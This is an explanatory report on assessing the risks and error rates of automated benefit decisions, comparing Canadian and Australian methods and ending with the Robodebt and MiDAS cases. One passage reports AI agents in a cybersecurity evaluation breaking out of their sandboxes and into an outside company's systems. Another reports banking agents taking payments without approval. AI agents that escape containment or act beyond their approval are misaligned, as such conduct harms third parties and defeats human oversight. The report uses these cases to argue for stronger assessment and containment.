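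An agency on 59 points therefore has good reason to look for one more, and any mitigation question can supply it. The point could come from a better way of catching cases where rent support is wrongly stopped, or from a privacy measure that has no effect on whether those decisions are right. Either way, the system is then allowed to decide alone, and a household that loses its rent support is equally badly off.

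A project's level changes only when the department completes a new assessment with updated information about the project. Adding a safeguard after launch does not lower the level by itself.

With a points system, anyone can redo the arithmetic, two departments with the same answers get the same level, and a team learns at the design stage which safeguards will count. But the weights are judgements. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Treasury Board set each question's points by considering its significance relative to the others, and gave extra points for the use of personal data. As a result, the data questions are worth up to 55 points, three more than all the questions about impact combined.

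### Australia's worst-rating rule

Australian officials consider eight categories of risk and judge, for each one, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A matrix combines the two judgements into a rating. The system's overall rating is the highest of the eight rather than a total, so a system rated low in seven categories and high in one is rated high.

The officials rate inherent risk, meaning the risk with the agency's standard controls in place but before any new safeguards are added. If any rating is medium or higher, the assessing officer has three options under the guidance: complete a full assessment, change the system's scope or function until every risk is low, or abandon the use.

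This means the rent-support agency has no reason to look for a sixtieth point, because privacy measures can't offset a high risk that households will wrongly lose their support. The agency could still lower the rating by changing what the system does. For instance, it could let the system renew support but not stop it, which would at least prevent the system from stopping support wrongly.

An Australian rating decides only whether officials must write the full assessment, while a Canadian Level III also determines who has to make the final decision. An Australian agency with a high rating has to work out its human oversight in that assessment, and a weak approving officer could accept too little oversight.

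### A rare catastrophe under both methods

Suppose a department uses software to renew operating permits for dams. The software handles forty permits a year by applying simple rules, which the department's staff wrote, to engineering measurements. It uses almost no personal data and is nearly always right, but if it renews the permit of a dam that is about to fail, hundreds of people may drown.

In the Canadian questionnaire, the department marks the impacts as irreversible and very high, and the system gets 48 of the 52 impact points. The other five parts of the questionnaire add only 15 points, because the project is small, the algorithm is easy to explain and the data are not sensitive. The total is 63 out of 169, or 37 per cent, which puts the system at Level II, so the software may renew the permits by itself.

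This is hard to reconcile with the directive's descriptions of the levels. In the 2024 draft, Level II is for decisions with moderate impacts that are likely reversible and short-term, and irreversible impacts belong to Level IV. But the score decides the level, and even the maximum 52 impact points make up only 31 per cent of the total. The department would need at least 35 points from elsewhere to reach Level III.

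The Australian method handles this case better because seven low ratings can't dilute the eighth. But its matrix combines consequence with likelihood, and nobody has good data on how often permit software misses a failing dam. Calling the disaster "rare" may lower the rating, and an assessor can easily believe it is rare when it hasn't happened in the three years since the software was installed.

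However, the worst-rating rule ignores how many risks a system has. A system with eight medium risks gets the same rating as a system with one, although eight medium problems in the same benefit office can easily do more harm. Adding up points does account for the number of risks.

An assessor can use both a points total and a minimum level. The total reflects how many things could go wrong at once, and the minimum covers the single worst outcome. If an error could kill someone or do other very serious, irreversible damage, a person makes the final decision whatever the total. The minimum should apply however unlikely the error is. Teams will learn which answer triggers it and become reluctant to give that answer, so someone outside the project should check the answers on severity and reversibility.

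### When the assessor does not know

Assessors often don't know the answer to a question, especially at the design stage. The Government of Canada tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when the answer is unknown, while the Digital Transformation Agency tells officials to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree.

Under the Canadian instruction, a department can lower its risk score by not finding out. Suppose the rent-support agency reaches 88 points only because of two answers, worth two points each, about how long the effects of a decision last and how much harm a wrongly excluded household suffers. If the agency had never studied either matter and chose the lowest option, it would have 84 points:

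84 ÷ 169 = 49.7 per cent, which is Level II

It would then be at the lower level without needing the sixtieth mitigation point.

The same instruction is cautious for the 41 mitigation questions, because a department that doesn't know whether a safeguard exists gets no credit for it. The instruction also does less harm if the department finds the missing answers before it repeats the questionnaire ahead of launch. But the gaps may remain in the second round, and the published result would then look the same as one based on evidence.

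The Australian rule makes the agency bear the consequences of its uncertainty, which it can reduce by running a test or asking tenants' groups. The rule can also push a team into a full assessment over a risk that turns out to be trivial, wasting some weeks of work. The Canadian mistake is more serious because it can leave thousands of households with a system that should never have made decisions alone.

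A Canadian department can follow its instructions and still protect itself by scoring the questionnaire twice, once with the lowest-scoring answer to each risk question it can't yet answer and once with the highest. If both totals give the same level, the missing answers don't affect the level. If the levels differ, the department should find those answers before launch or apply the stricter safeguards.

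### Systems under test

Canada's directive exempts systems that departments use only for research or run in a test environment, to avoid burdening researchers or discouraging them from exploring what the technology can do. The exemption makes sense because testing lets an agency find errors before they hurt anyone, and requiring a long form for every experiment would mean fewer experiments.

Even a small trial counts as production if its results contribute to decisions about real people, so the system needs an assessment first. This would apply if the rent-support agency tried its system on 500 households and used the results in decisions about them. The agency would only be testing if it ran last year's cases through a copy of the system and ignored the results.

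The 2024 draft defines a test environment as one that "does not impact real clients", so the exclusion depends on a condition that the agency can only expect to be true before the test. If the test copy still has a working login to the live mail system, for example, it could send 200 households a letter stopping their support. The test would then have affected real clients without a prior assessment.

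In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had placed the agents in separate sandboxes, environments meant to isolate software, but about 1,200 of them communicated with one another between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, investigated the incident with two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. The three worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's summary, reposted by beSpacific (2026), which is little time for an incident of this size. But nobody disputes that the test reached an organisation that had not agreed to take part, which is the fact that matters here.

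More than one company has reported such incidents. Google reported in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic had reported similar incidents (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers laboratory tests whose agents end up acting on real organisations' computers. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but it doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions. A company can argue that it never meant to test in the real world and that its agents left the laboratory exercise against its wishes. Opponents can reply that the agents did act on real organisations' computers, and that the exclusion makes little sense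 if a developer with weak containment can still benefit from it. The second argument better fits the exclusion's purpose, but the first is closer to the wording of the Act, which defines real-world testing as something a developer sets out to do.

The European Commission has acted as though it has the power to investigate. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the replies by 6 December and could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

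Even if the Commission wins that argument, developers will not have to carry out an Article 27 assessment for their tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Article 27 covers listed high-risk uses, such as deciding on benefits, and a cybersecurity evaluation is not one of them.

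An organisation can close the gap in its own procedures by checking what a system can reach during a test. Before the rent-support agency runs its copy, someone should list every live connection the copy has, including payments, letters, tenants' records and the internet, then remove them all and confirm they are gone. If the agency needs to keep a connection, for instance to find out whether the payment software accepts the results, it should treat the test as a launch and complete the assessment first.

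## Estimating how often the system is wrong

The rent-support system reduces or stops support in 30,000 cases a year. The agency can estimate how many of those decisions are wrong by having officials redo a random sample. The estimate depends on what the agency counts as wrong, so it should write down its definition before the review starts.

### What counts as an error

A decision can be wrong because it breaks the law, rests on wrong facts, or differs from what a careful official would have decided. If the law requires wages to be averaged over a year and the software uses only one month, the decision breaks the law. If the software applies the right rule to the income of another person with the same name, the decision rests on wrong facts. Other cases need judgement, such as whether a nephew who sleeps on the sofa three nights a week belongs to the household, and these can only be checked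 against what a careful official with all the documents would decide.

In its studies of rent support, HUD, the US federal housing department, counted any calculation or eligibility result as an error if following all its rules would have produced a different one. It also recorded procedural errors, where staff had not followed the rules but the amount was right.

*Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), sorts errors by who caused them, into fraud, claimant error and official error. An official error is a mistake or delay by the authorities that nobody outside them contributed to. The main underpayment figure now includes only official errors, so underpayments caused by a household's mistake on a form are reported in a different publication. The rent-support agency should count every decision that leaves a household with the wrong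 result, and record the cause separately.

The agency should also count cases where the system wrongly stops support separately from cases where it wrongly continues it. If the agency requires stronger evidence before the system stops a payment, wrongful stops will fall and wrongful continuations will probably rise. Subtracting one from the other understates the total error. *HUD Rental Assistance*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), reports that mistakes by programme administrators led HUD to overpay an estimated $896 million in rent subsidies in 2003 and underpay $519 million. The net figure is $377 million, but the mistakes add up to about $1.4 billion.

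### Getting a reference answer

The agency needs a reference answer to know whether a decision was wrong. This is the result it accepts as correct for that case. It draws the cases to check at random from the software's log for the whole year. Complaints are a poor source of cases because many tenants who get a wrong result never complain.

The reviewing officials should not see what the system decided. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view.

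A specially trained DWP team reviewed 2,976 Housing Benefit claims for the latest estimates, according to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). DWP samples claims in payment, so the sample would not normally include a household whose claim has already closed. An agency that wants to find benefits that were wrongly stopped has to sample decisions instead.

Reviewers also need to contact the tenant, since a file can be consistent but wrong. Before the 2021–22 financial year, DWP looked for official errors in State Pension using only information it already held. Once reviewers began contacting pensioners, they found new types of error.

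Some tenants won't reply. DWP assumes fraud when a claimant doesn't supply the requested evidence and the claim ends. It recently began to remove that assumption for Universal Credit claimants who come back and provide the evidence. That change alone cut the previous year's fraud estimate by £130 million. The rent-support agency could instead report unanswered cases as unknown and calculate the error rate both with and without them.

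Two officials should decide each case separately, and a third should examine the cases where they disagree. If the law allows either result, the agency should label the case disputed. If reviewers agree that 45 of 1,500 decisions are wrong and can't settle another 15, the agency should report an error rate of 3 per cent and add that it would be 4 per cent if all the disputed cases were errors.

The second opinion matters because errors are rare. If a single reviewer wrongly marked 1 in 100 correct decisions as errors, that would add about 15 false errors to the 45 real ones.

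### From 45 errors to a yearly figure

The error rate in the sample is 45 ÷ 1,500, or 3 per cent. Another random sample would give a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures that variation, is:

√(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 1,500) = 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points

Adding and subtracting about two standard errors from the estimate gives a rough 95 per cent interval. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small percentages, gives an interval of 2.2 to 4.0 per cent. If the agency repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true rate.

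An error rate of 3 per cent across 30,000 decisions a year means 900 wrong decisions, with a range of about 670 to 1,200. Halving the width of that range would mean checking about 6,000 cases. Precision depends mainly on the number of cases checked and hardly at all on their share of the total, which is why DWP can estimate a national rate from 0.16 per cent of Housing Benefit claims.

The agency could make the same 900 errors look much rarer by dividing them by all 190,000 autonomous decisions, which gives less than 0.5 per cent. That calculation assumes every renewal was right, which nobody has checked. The 160,000 renewals need their own sample, because even a 1 per cent error rate would mean 1,600 wrong renewals a year.

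### Groups hidden by the average

Suppose tenants who pay every four weeks account for 5 per cent of the reductions and stops. About 75 of the 1,500 sampled cases would be theirs. If 18 of the 45 errors fall in this group, its error rate is 24 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for everyone else. The group's interval is wide, at 16 to 35 per cent, but even the lower end is several times the overall rate of 3 per cent.

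The sample could miss errors that affect a smaller group. If the group makes up 1 per cent of cases, the sample will contain about 15 from that group. Even if the system is wrong in one in ten of the group's cases, there is a 21 per cent chance (0.9¹⁵) that the sample will include none of these errors.

The approximate sample size for a group is:

n = 3.84 × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

The number of cases the agency needs to check depends mainly on the expected error rate and the margin of error it will accept. If the expected rate is 3 per cent, the agency needs about 280 cases for a margin of two percentage points either way and about 1,120 for a margin of one point. Estimating the error rate for one group can therefore take almost as many cases as estimating it for the whole population.

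The agency can draw extra cases from the groups it worries about, but it must then weight the results. If it raises the four-weekly group from 75 to 280 cases and pools all the cases unweighted, it will report an overall error rate of about 5.5 per cent. Weighting the group at its true share of 5 per cent brings the estimate back to 3 per cent.

Even a large national sample may be too small for this kind of breakdown. DWP reviewed 13,043 claims across six benefits and still can't give estimates for individual parts of the country.

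The agency also has to read the 45 wrong cases for a common cause, to find groups it didn't think of. DWP reports that one old fault in recording years spent caring for others accounts for £6 in every £10 of the State Pension underpayments that come from contribution records. But anyone who compares enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance, so the agency should check a suspected group with a fresh sample.

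### Why the estimate stops being valid

The 3 per cent figure applies only to one version of the system and to cases from one period. The Digital Transformation Agency distinguishes data drift, where the inputs no longer resemble the training data, from concept drift, where the relationship between the inputs and the correct result changes. Data drift occurs if, for example, employers start reporting wages weekly. Concept drift occurs if a court rules that an allowance no longer counts as income, because the same payslip then leads to a different correct result.

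A model update can raise the error rate. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested AI agents on business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4 per cent of attempts, and its later GPT-6 Astra in 58.3 per cent. An agency whose provider changes the model therefore needs a new sample to estimate the error rate, even if the provider calls the change an upgrade.

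People also adapt to the system, and some tenants will learn which answers get a quick renewal. Officials who now decide few cases themselves may lose practice, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Their reference answers would then become less reliable.

The interval comes from a sample of the previous year's cases, so it also leaves out faults that haven't happened yet. If a corrupted tax file makes the system stop support for 2,000 households in one night, that is more than twice the number of errors the agency estimated for a whole year. Alongside the error rate, the agency should therefore report the largest number of cases the system can decide before anyone would notice a fault. Audits during operation can reduce that number.

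Sometimes an agency has no recent measurement of its error rate. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025 26* (2026) describes how DWP carries forward an old rate for benefits it didn't sample that year, and usually uses the rate of a similar benefit for those it has never measured. This is a reasonable stopgap if readers can see which rates weren't measured that year, but after a major software change the old rate is little more than a guess.

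### When one task takes fifty steps

An agent may fail a task by making one mistake in a long series of steps. If every step has to be right, and each has the same independent probability of success, the probability that the whole task succeeds is the probability for one step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
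| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a less than even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. The calculation is useful as a warning, but it assumes that steps are independent, which they rarely are. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or build on it and make more.

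Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the independence assumption directly in *APIFlow-Bench*. They gave 19 models small software tasks, both separately and in chains of 20. If the tasks were independent, the success rates on the separate tasks would imply that 41 per cent of the chains would succeed, but 74 per cent did. Part of the gap arises because the grading checked only the last task and the earlier steps it depended on. The other likely reason is that an agent that succeeds at the first tasks in a particular environment tends to succeed at the later ones too.

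There is also evidence in the other direction. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long runs to 44 per cent in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first error. To allow for this, an assessor can replace the fixed failure rate with a separate risk for each step, given that nothing has failed so far:

S = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ)

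If the risk of error is 1 per cent per step for the first 25 steps and 3 per cent for the next 25, the chance of success is 36 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent if the risk stays at 1 per cent throughout. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that runs tend to end either well or very badly, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. A deployer should therefore test complete tasks and multiply per-step success rates only for a first guess.

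### What repeated runs show

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers measure this by repeating each task and counting the tasks on which the agent succeeds every time. Li and colleagues ran 507 tasks 20 times each, and Wan and colleagues ran 467 tasks five times each. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 50 simulated banking tasks. The table shows results for the half of those tasks that came as a single instruction.

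| Study and model | Attempts per task | Average success | Tasks right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues: Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Rupawalla: GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Rupawalla: Gemini 4 Argon | 8 | 38.5% | 0% |
| Wan and colleagues: GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 68.5% | 42.2% |

The last column can't be compared between studies, because succeeding 20 times in a row is harder than succeeding five times in a row. But it shows how differently two models with similar averages can behave. Claude Opus 5 was right every time on almost half the tasks, and succeeded in about 36 per cent of attempts on the rest. If a deployer could tell in advance which tasks belong to the first group, it could let the agent handle them on its own.

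A system's average error rate matters more than its consistency for estimating how many errors it will make in a year. If it decides each household's case once, it will make errors at its average rate on those cases, however consistent it is.

An agent can be consistently wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts at a task, so an agent that always fails gets the same perfect score as one that always succeeds. The paper also reports that, across 15 models released over about two years, accuracy rose while overall reliability, which combines consistency with robustness and predictability, improved only slightly.

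If an agent makes the same mistake every time, repeating the task won't expose it, and the results have to be checked against a correct reference answer. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the agents had to credit a merchant for returned payments and collect the fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, they deducted the fees from the credit and then charged them again. All four models made this mistake, so asking a second model to check the first would probably not have helped much.

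The studies also show why a deployer should count forbidden actions separately from unfinished work. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents doing customer-service tasks respected every prohibition in 91.2 per cent of 2,640 trials but met every requirement in only 66.8 per cent. In most of the failures, therefore, agents left the job incomplete or did it wrongly without breaking a prohibition. The bank tasks included more dangerous failures. In 41 of 255 attempts in which agents made payments or took other actions that needed approval, they acted without it or used an amount other than the approved one. Rupawalla concludes that organisations should not yet let agents run financial work unsupervised.

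### What a benchmark score can tell a deployer

An agent's average success rate on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds at one kind of task 20 per cent of the time and at another 80 per cent. If three-quarters of the tasks are of the first kind, the average is 35 per cent. With the proportions reversed, the same agent would average 65 per cent.

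More runs don't solve this. By their formula, the variance of the average is:

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, and the agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time on half of them and 30 per cent on the others. With eight runs per task, the standard error of the overall success rate is 4.7 percentage points. Running each task a thousand times would reduce it only to 4.2, but using 200 tasks with eight runs each would reduce it to 2.3. These figures assume the tasks are a random sample of the deployer's work, which benchmark tasks almost never are.

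The test's answer key may also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in one well-known benchmark, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

A deployer can use benchmark scores to drop weak candidates and to learn what kinds of mistakes to look for, but it has to test the system on its own cases to estimate its own error rate. It should decide in advance what result it will accept, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends, because a team that has already seen a 3 per cent error rate will find reasons to accept it. The limit should be stricter for a system that acts alone. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

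### Comparing the system with the officials it replaced

A 3 per cent error rate may be better or worse than the officials' own, and many organisations don't know which. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) warns that organisations may be "in the dark" about the quality of human decisions unless they measure those too.

DWP's published error rates are not directly comparable with the software's 3 per cent. DWP found that 18 in 100 Housing Benefit claims were wrong, 15 of them because the claimant received too much. Those 18 include fraud and claimants' own mistakes, and they come from a sample of claims in payment rather than decisions to reduce or stop support, so the figures do not show that the software is six times as accurate. In Universal Credit, 8.5 per cent of spending was overpaid, but officials' errors accounted for only 0.8 percentage points of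 that.

For a fair comparison, the agency can have the same reviewers apply the same definition to 1,500 reductions and stops that officials decided before the system arrived. It should leave out the kind of case that the system now passes to an official. Otherwise, only the officials' record will include the hardest cases.

Suppose the reviewers find 60 errors, or 4 per cent. The system's error rate then seems one percentage point lower, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 0.3 points higher to 2.3 points lower, so the agency can't yet say that the system makes fewer mistakes.

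The two sets of errors may also differ in their causes. Of the software's 45 errors, 18 come from one faulty treatment of four-weekly pay. If the agency corrects that fault without creating another, the software's error rate falls to 1.8 per cent. The officials' 60 errors may have dozens of causes, in which case no single correction would lower their error rate as much.

Officials can also improve. According to GAO, HUD's estimate of wrong payments caused by administrators' errors fell 39 per cent between 2000 and 2003. An agency that compares its software only with officials' error rate last year overlooks how much the same money could reduce errors if spent on training, better forms or more time per case.

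## Estimating what the errors cost

The rent-support system wrongly reduces or stops support in about 900 cases a year. To put a cost on those errors, the agency has to work out five things:

- severity, or how bad one error is for the household it hits
- how many households it hits
- how long each one waits for a correction
- how much of the damage the correction undoes
- who bears the loss

The assessor can include the first three in a monetary total but usually has to report the last two alongside it.

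### The expected loss

For money that the agency wrongly withholds, the formula is:

expected yearly loss = decisions × error rate × monthly loss × months until correction

Suppose the average wrong decision withholds $600 a month and the agency takes four months to put it right:

30,000 × 0.03 × $600 × 4 = $2,160,000

This figure is an average over many years, and any one year's may be higher or lower. Uncertainty about the error rate alone means the true average could be between about $1.6 million and $2.9 million.

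The formula is most useful for comparing remedies. If the agency fixes how the software treats four-weekly pay, the error rate falls to 1.8 per cent and the loss to about $1.3 million. If it leaves the software unchanged but corrects each error within one month, the loss falls to $540,000. So answering complaints faster would save households more than repairing the largest known fault. Doing both would reduce the loss to $324,000.

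Multiplying averages underestimates the total loss when the households that lose most each month also wait longest. Suppose half of the 900 households lose $300 a month and wait one month, while the other half lose $900 a month and wait seven. Multiplying the averages of $600 and four months across all 900 households gives $2.16 million, but the actual total is $2.97 million. The agency should therefore calculate each sampled household's loss before adding the losses together.

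The four-month estimate may also be too short, because an agency usually bases it on complaints it has settled. If 300 of the 900 households never complain, they may go without the money until the next yearly renewal. The loss is then $1.44 million for the households that complained and $2.16 million for those that didn't, a total of $3.6 million.

### What the sum leaves out

If 2 per cent of the 900 households fall behind with the rent and lose their homes, the system causes 18 evictions a year. The agency can later pay each family the $2,400 it withheld, but by then someone else lives in the flat and the children may have changed schools.

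It is better to report the $2.16 million withheld and the 18 homes lost as separate figures, so that the approving officer sees both. If an assessor instead priced each eviction at $50,000 and added it to the total, the 18 evictions would add $900,000 and look like a smaller problem than the late payments. The agency could also then offset an eviction with savings elsewhere.

The 2 per cent figure also needs evidence, and the error sample is too small to provide it. If the figure is right, the agency would expect about one eviction among the 45 wrong decisions, with a 40 per cent chance (0.98⁴⁵) of finding none. It would have to follow up every error it confirms over several years, or ask tenants' groups and the courts for their figures. The formula also ignores how long an error lasts. A landlord may overlook one missed payment but not four, so correcting the error in the first month probably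 prevents most evictions.

Hardly any of this cost appears in the agency's accounts. The household borrows, the landlord waits for the rent and the city pays for the shelter. The agency holds $2.16 million that it already owed, and it keeps the share of any household whose error it never finds. Caetano and colleagues warn that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk wherever an assessment leaves room for discretion, which they say was clear from their conversations with risk and compliance staff.

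The formula also leaves out wrong renewals. A household overpaid by $150 a month owes $1,800 after a year and has usually spent the money.

### Scales for harm that has no price

When an assessor can't put a monetary value on a harm, most official methods rate it by level of severity. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency gives officials a table with five levels: insignificant, minor, moderate, major and severe. The table describes each level for each of the eight risk categories. For harm to people, organisations or the environment, "minor" includes isolated incidents that mildly affect the public, "major" includes significant harm with potentially lasting damage, and "severe" means profound harm to broad sections of the public.

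The 18 evictions don't fit any single rating in this table. Each one does lasting damage, which points to "major", but they are isolated among 200,000 cases, which points to "minor". The table combines how badly an error hurts one person with how many people it hurts, so two honest officials can reach different ratings. They can avoid this by rating the worst harm to a single household separately from the number of households harmed.

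The same five steps apply to the government's reputation. One sign of a "severe" consequence here is that the minister loses confidence in the agency. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating, so a mistake that embarrasses the minister can be rated as high as one that makes people homeless.

A scale that one organisation applies to its own system can also miss harm that builds up across many organisations. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, took an impact scale from the US standards institute NIST and added factors that could make consequences severe for society as a whole. They point out that risks to individuals can become large-scale when they accumulate or occur at the same time. If thirty agencies buy the same rent software, each may rate a fault as moderate, even though it would stop support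 in thirty cities on the same night.

After the inherent rating, Australian officials give a residual rating that accounts for new safeguards. For every risk they first rated medium or high, they list the safeguards and explain how these changed the rating.

A safeguard usually changes only one of the five components. A complaints line that settles errors within a month cuts the expected loss from $2.16 million to $540,000, but the system still makes 900 wrong decisions. The officials should write down which component each safeguard changes and what evidence they have for the change. If the complaints line doesn't exist yet, the lower rating is a forecast.

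### Multiplying ranks

Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways a system can fail and rank each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detectability (10 means very hard to notice). Then they multiply the three ranks and start with the failure that has the highest product. For the rent-support system, part of the list might look like this.

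| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support stops because the software counts four-weekly pay twice | 9 | 6 | 7 | 378 |
| Letter gives the wrong office opening hours | 2 | 9 | 7 | 126 |
| Support stops because of another person's income | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |

By this method, the agency should correct the opening hours before it deals with households that lose their support because of a stranger's income.

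Critics object that the product is meaningless because ranks give only an order. Severity 9 is worse than severity 2, but multiplication treats it as four and a half times as bad, which nobody has measured. In the table, if no failure has severity 1, the team can rate the wrong opening hours 1 instead of 2 without changing the order of severities. The product then drops from 126 to 63, and the household with the stranger's income moves ahead. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations dropped the product from their joint handbook and replaced it with a table that puts severity first.

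Ranks can still help a team decide what to work on when it has forty possible failures and only two weeks, too little time to measure them all. The four-weekly fault ranks at least as high as the mix-up of incomes on all three scales, so it comes first whatever numbers the team assigns to the steps on each scale. The mix-up ranks above the opening hours on some scales and below it on others, and multiplying the ranks doesn't settle which should come first. To decide, the team has to go back to the number of cases and what happens to each household.

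### A score for agents

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for AI agents in financial firms that also multiplies ranks:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is impact, from 1 for an agent that only looks things up to 10 for one that can write directly to a trading or credit system without confirmation. A is the degree of autonomy, from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. T is the total number of points for the agent's tools, capped at 20. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5, one that reads external data adds 1, one that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes adds 5. The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more go into the top tier, which gets the strictest checks, and those that score below 15.2 go into the lowest.

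A credit-decision agent with I = 10, A = 5 and T = 9.5 scores 33.8, which puts it in the top tier. An agent that indexes documents with 60 read-only tools scores only 9.2. If the score were a simple sum with no limit on T, the indexing agent would have scored 32, almost as much as some trading agents.

Unlike most official questionnaires, the score accounts for whether an agent's tools can make irreversible changes. But multiplying impact by autonomy causes the problem just described. An agent with impact 8 that asks before every action gets the same product as one with impact 2 and autonomy 4. If a person approves every action, the score can't exceed 14, so the agent stays in the lowest tier however much damage it could do, which is reasonable only if the approver reads each request.

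The limit of 20 on T also means that four tools that can wire money irreversibly score the same as forty read-only tools, and a fifth wiring tool adds nothing. Below that limit, adding tools can move an agent into a higher tier. An agent with impact 5 and autonomy 4 starts at 12, in the lowest tier, and sixteen read-only tools bring it to 15.2, in the middle tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj write that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, which holds for an agent with almost no impact or autonomy.

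The pair chose the weights themselves and tested the framework on a simulated inventory of 17 agents rather than on real losses. A firm can use the score to decide which agents to examine first, but not to estimate how many customers an agent will harm or for how long, because the formula includes neither.

### Three public cases

Governments have already run systems like the hypothetical one without estimating how much harm the errors would cause. In the three best-known cases, fixed rules caused most of the harm, and human involvement varied widely.

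| Case | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Calculated debts by fixed rules | Benefit recipients had to supply the evidence; staff reassessed disputed debts |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Flagged and often decided fraud by fixed rules | Nobody in about two-thirds of the cases later reviewed; an investigator in the rest |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Used machine learning to pick applications for checking | Officials checked the files and reclaimed the money |

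From July 2016, under the scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with tax records. If a recipient didn't reply or left gaps, the software spread the income evenly over the whole period of employment. For example, someone might have earned $13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when they claimed benefits. If the tax record showed the job as lasting all year, the software assigned $500 to every fortnight, and the person appeared to have hidden that income while on benefits.

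The department had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year, which it judged the riskiest of roughly 300,000 mismatches. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, reports that the department planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17. It also stopped using its legal powers to get wage details from employers and left that to recipients, some of whom needed payslips from firms that no longer existed. One casual security guard's debt fell from A$3,777.43 to zero after he updated his income details.

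Glenn, then Australia's acting ombudsman, asked the department how many debts it expected to be too high and how many too low, but the department had never modelled this. At the planned volume, a wrong debt in one case in twenty would have affected about 39,000 people a year, nearly twice as many as the old process investigated altogether.

Glenn nevertheless accepted the debts as accurate on the information the department had. That test was too generous, because the problem was the information the department lacked. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reports that the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in 2019 and decided in 2020 to reduce to zero all debts that relied on averaging. *Accountability and justice* reports that by then the government had raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued some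 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the commission's verdict that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the US state of Michigan let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. The state later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings against people who had not appealed, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

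| Who made the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from an older report by the Associated Press (2017), when the state had reviewed only 22,427 cases. Even at the lower rate of 85 per cent, the computer alone made about 34,000 wrong findings.

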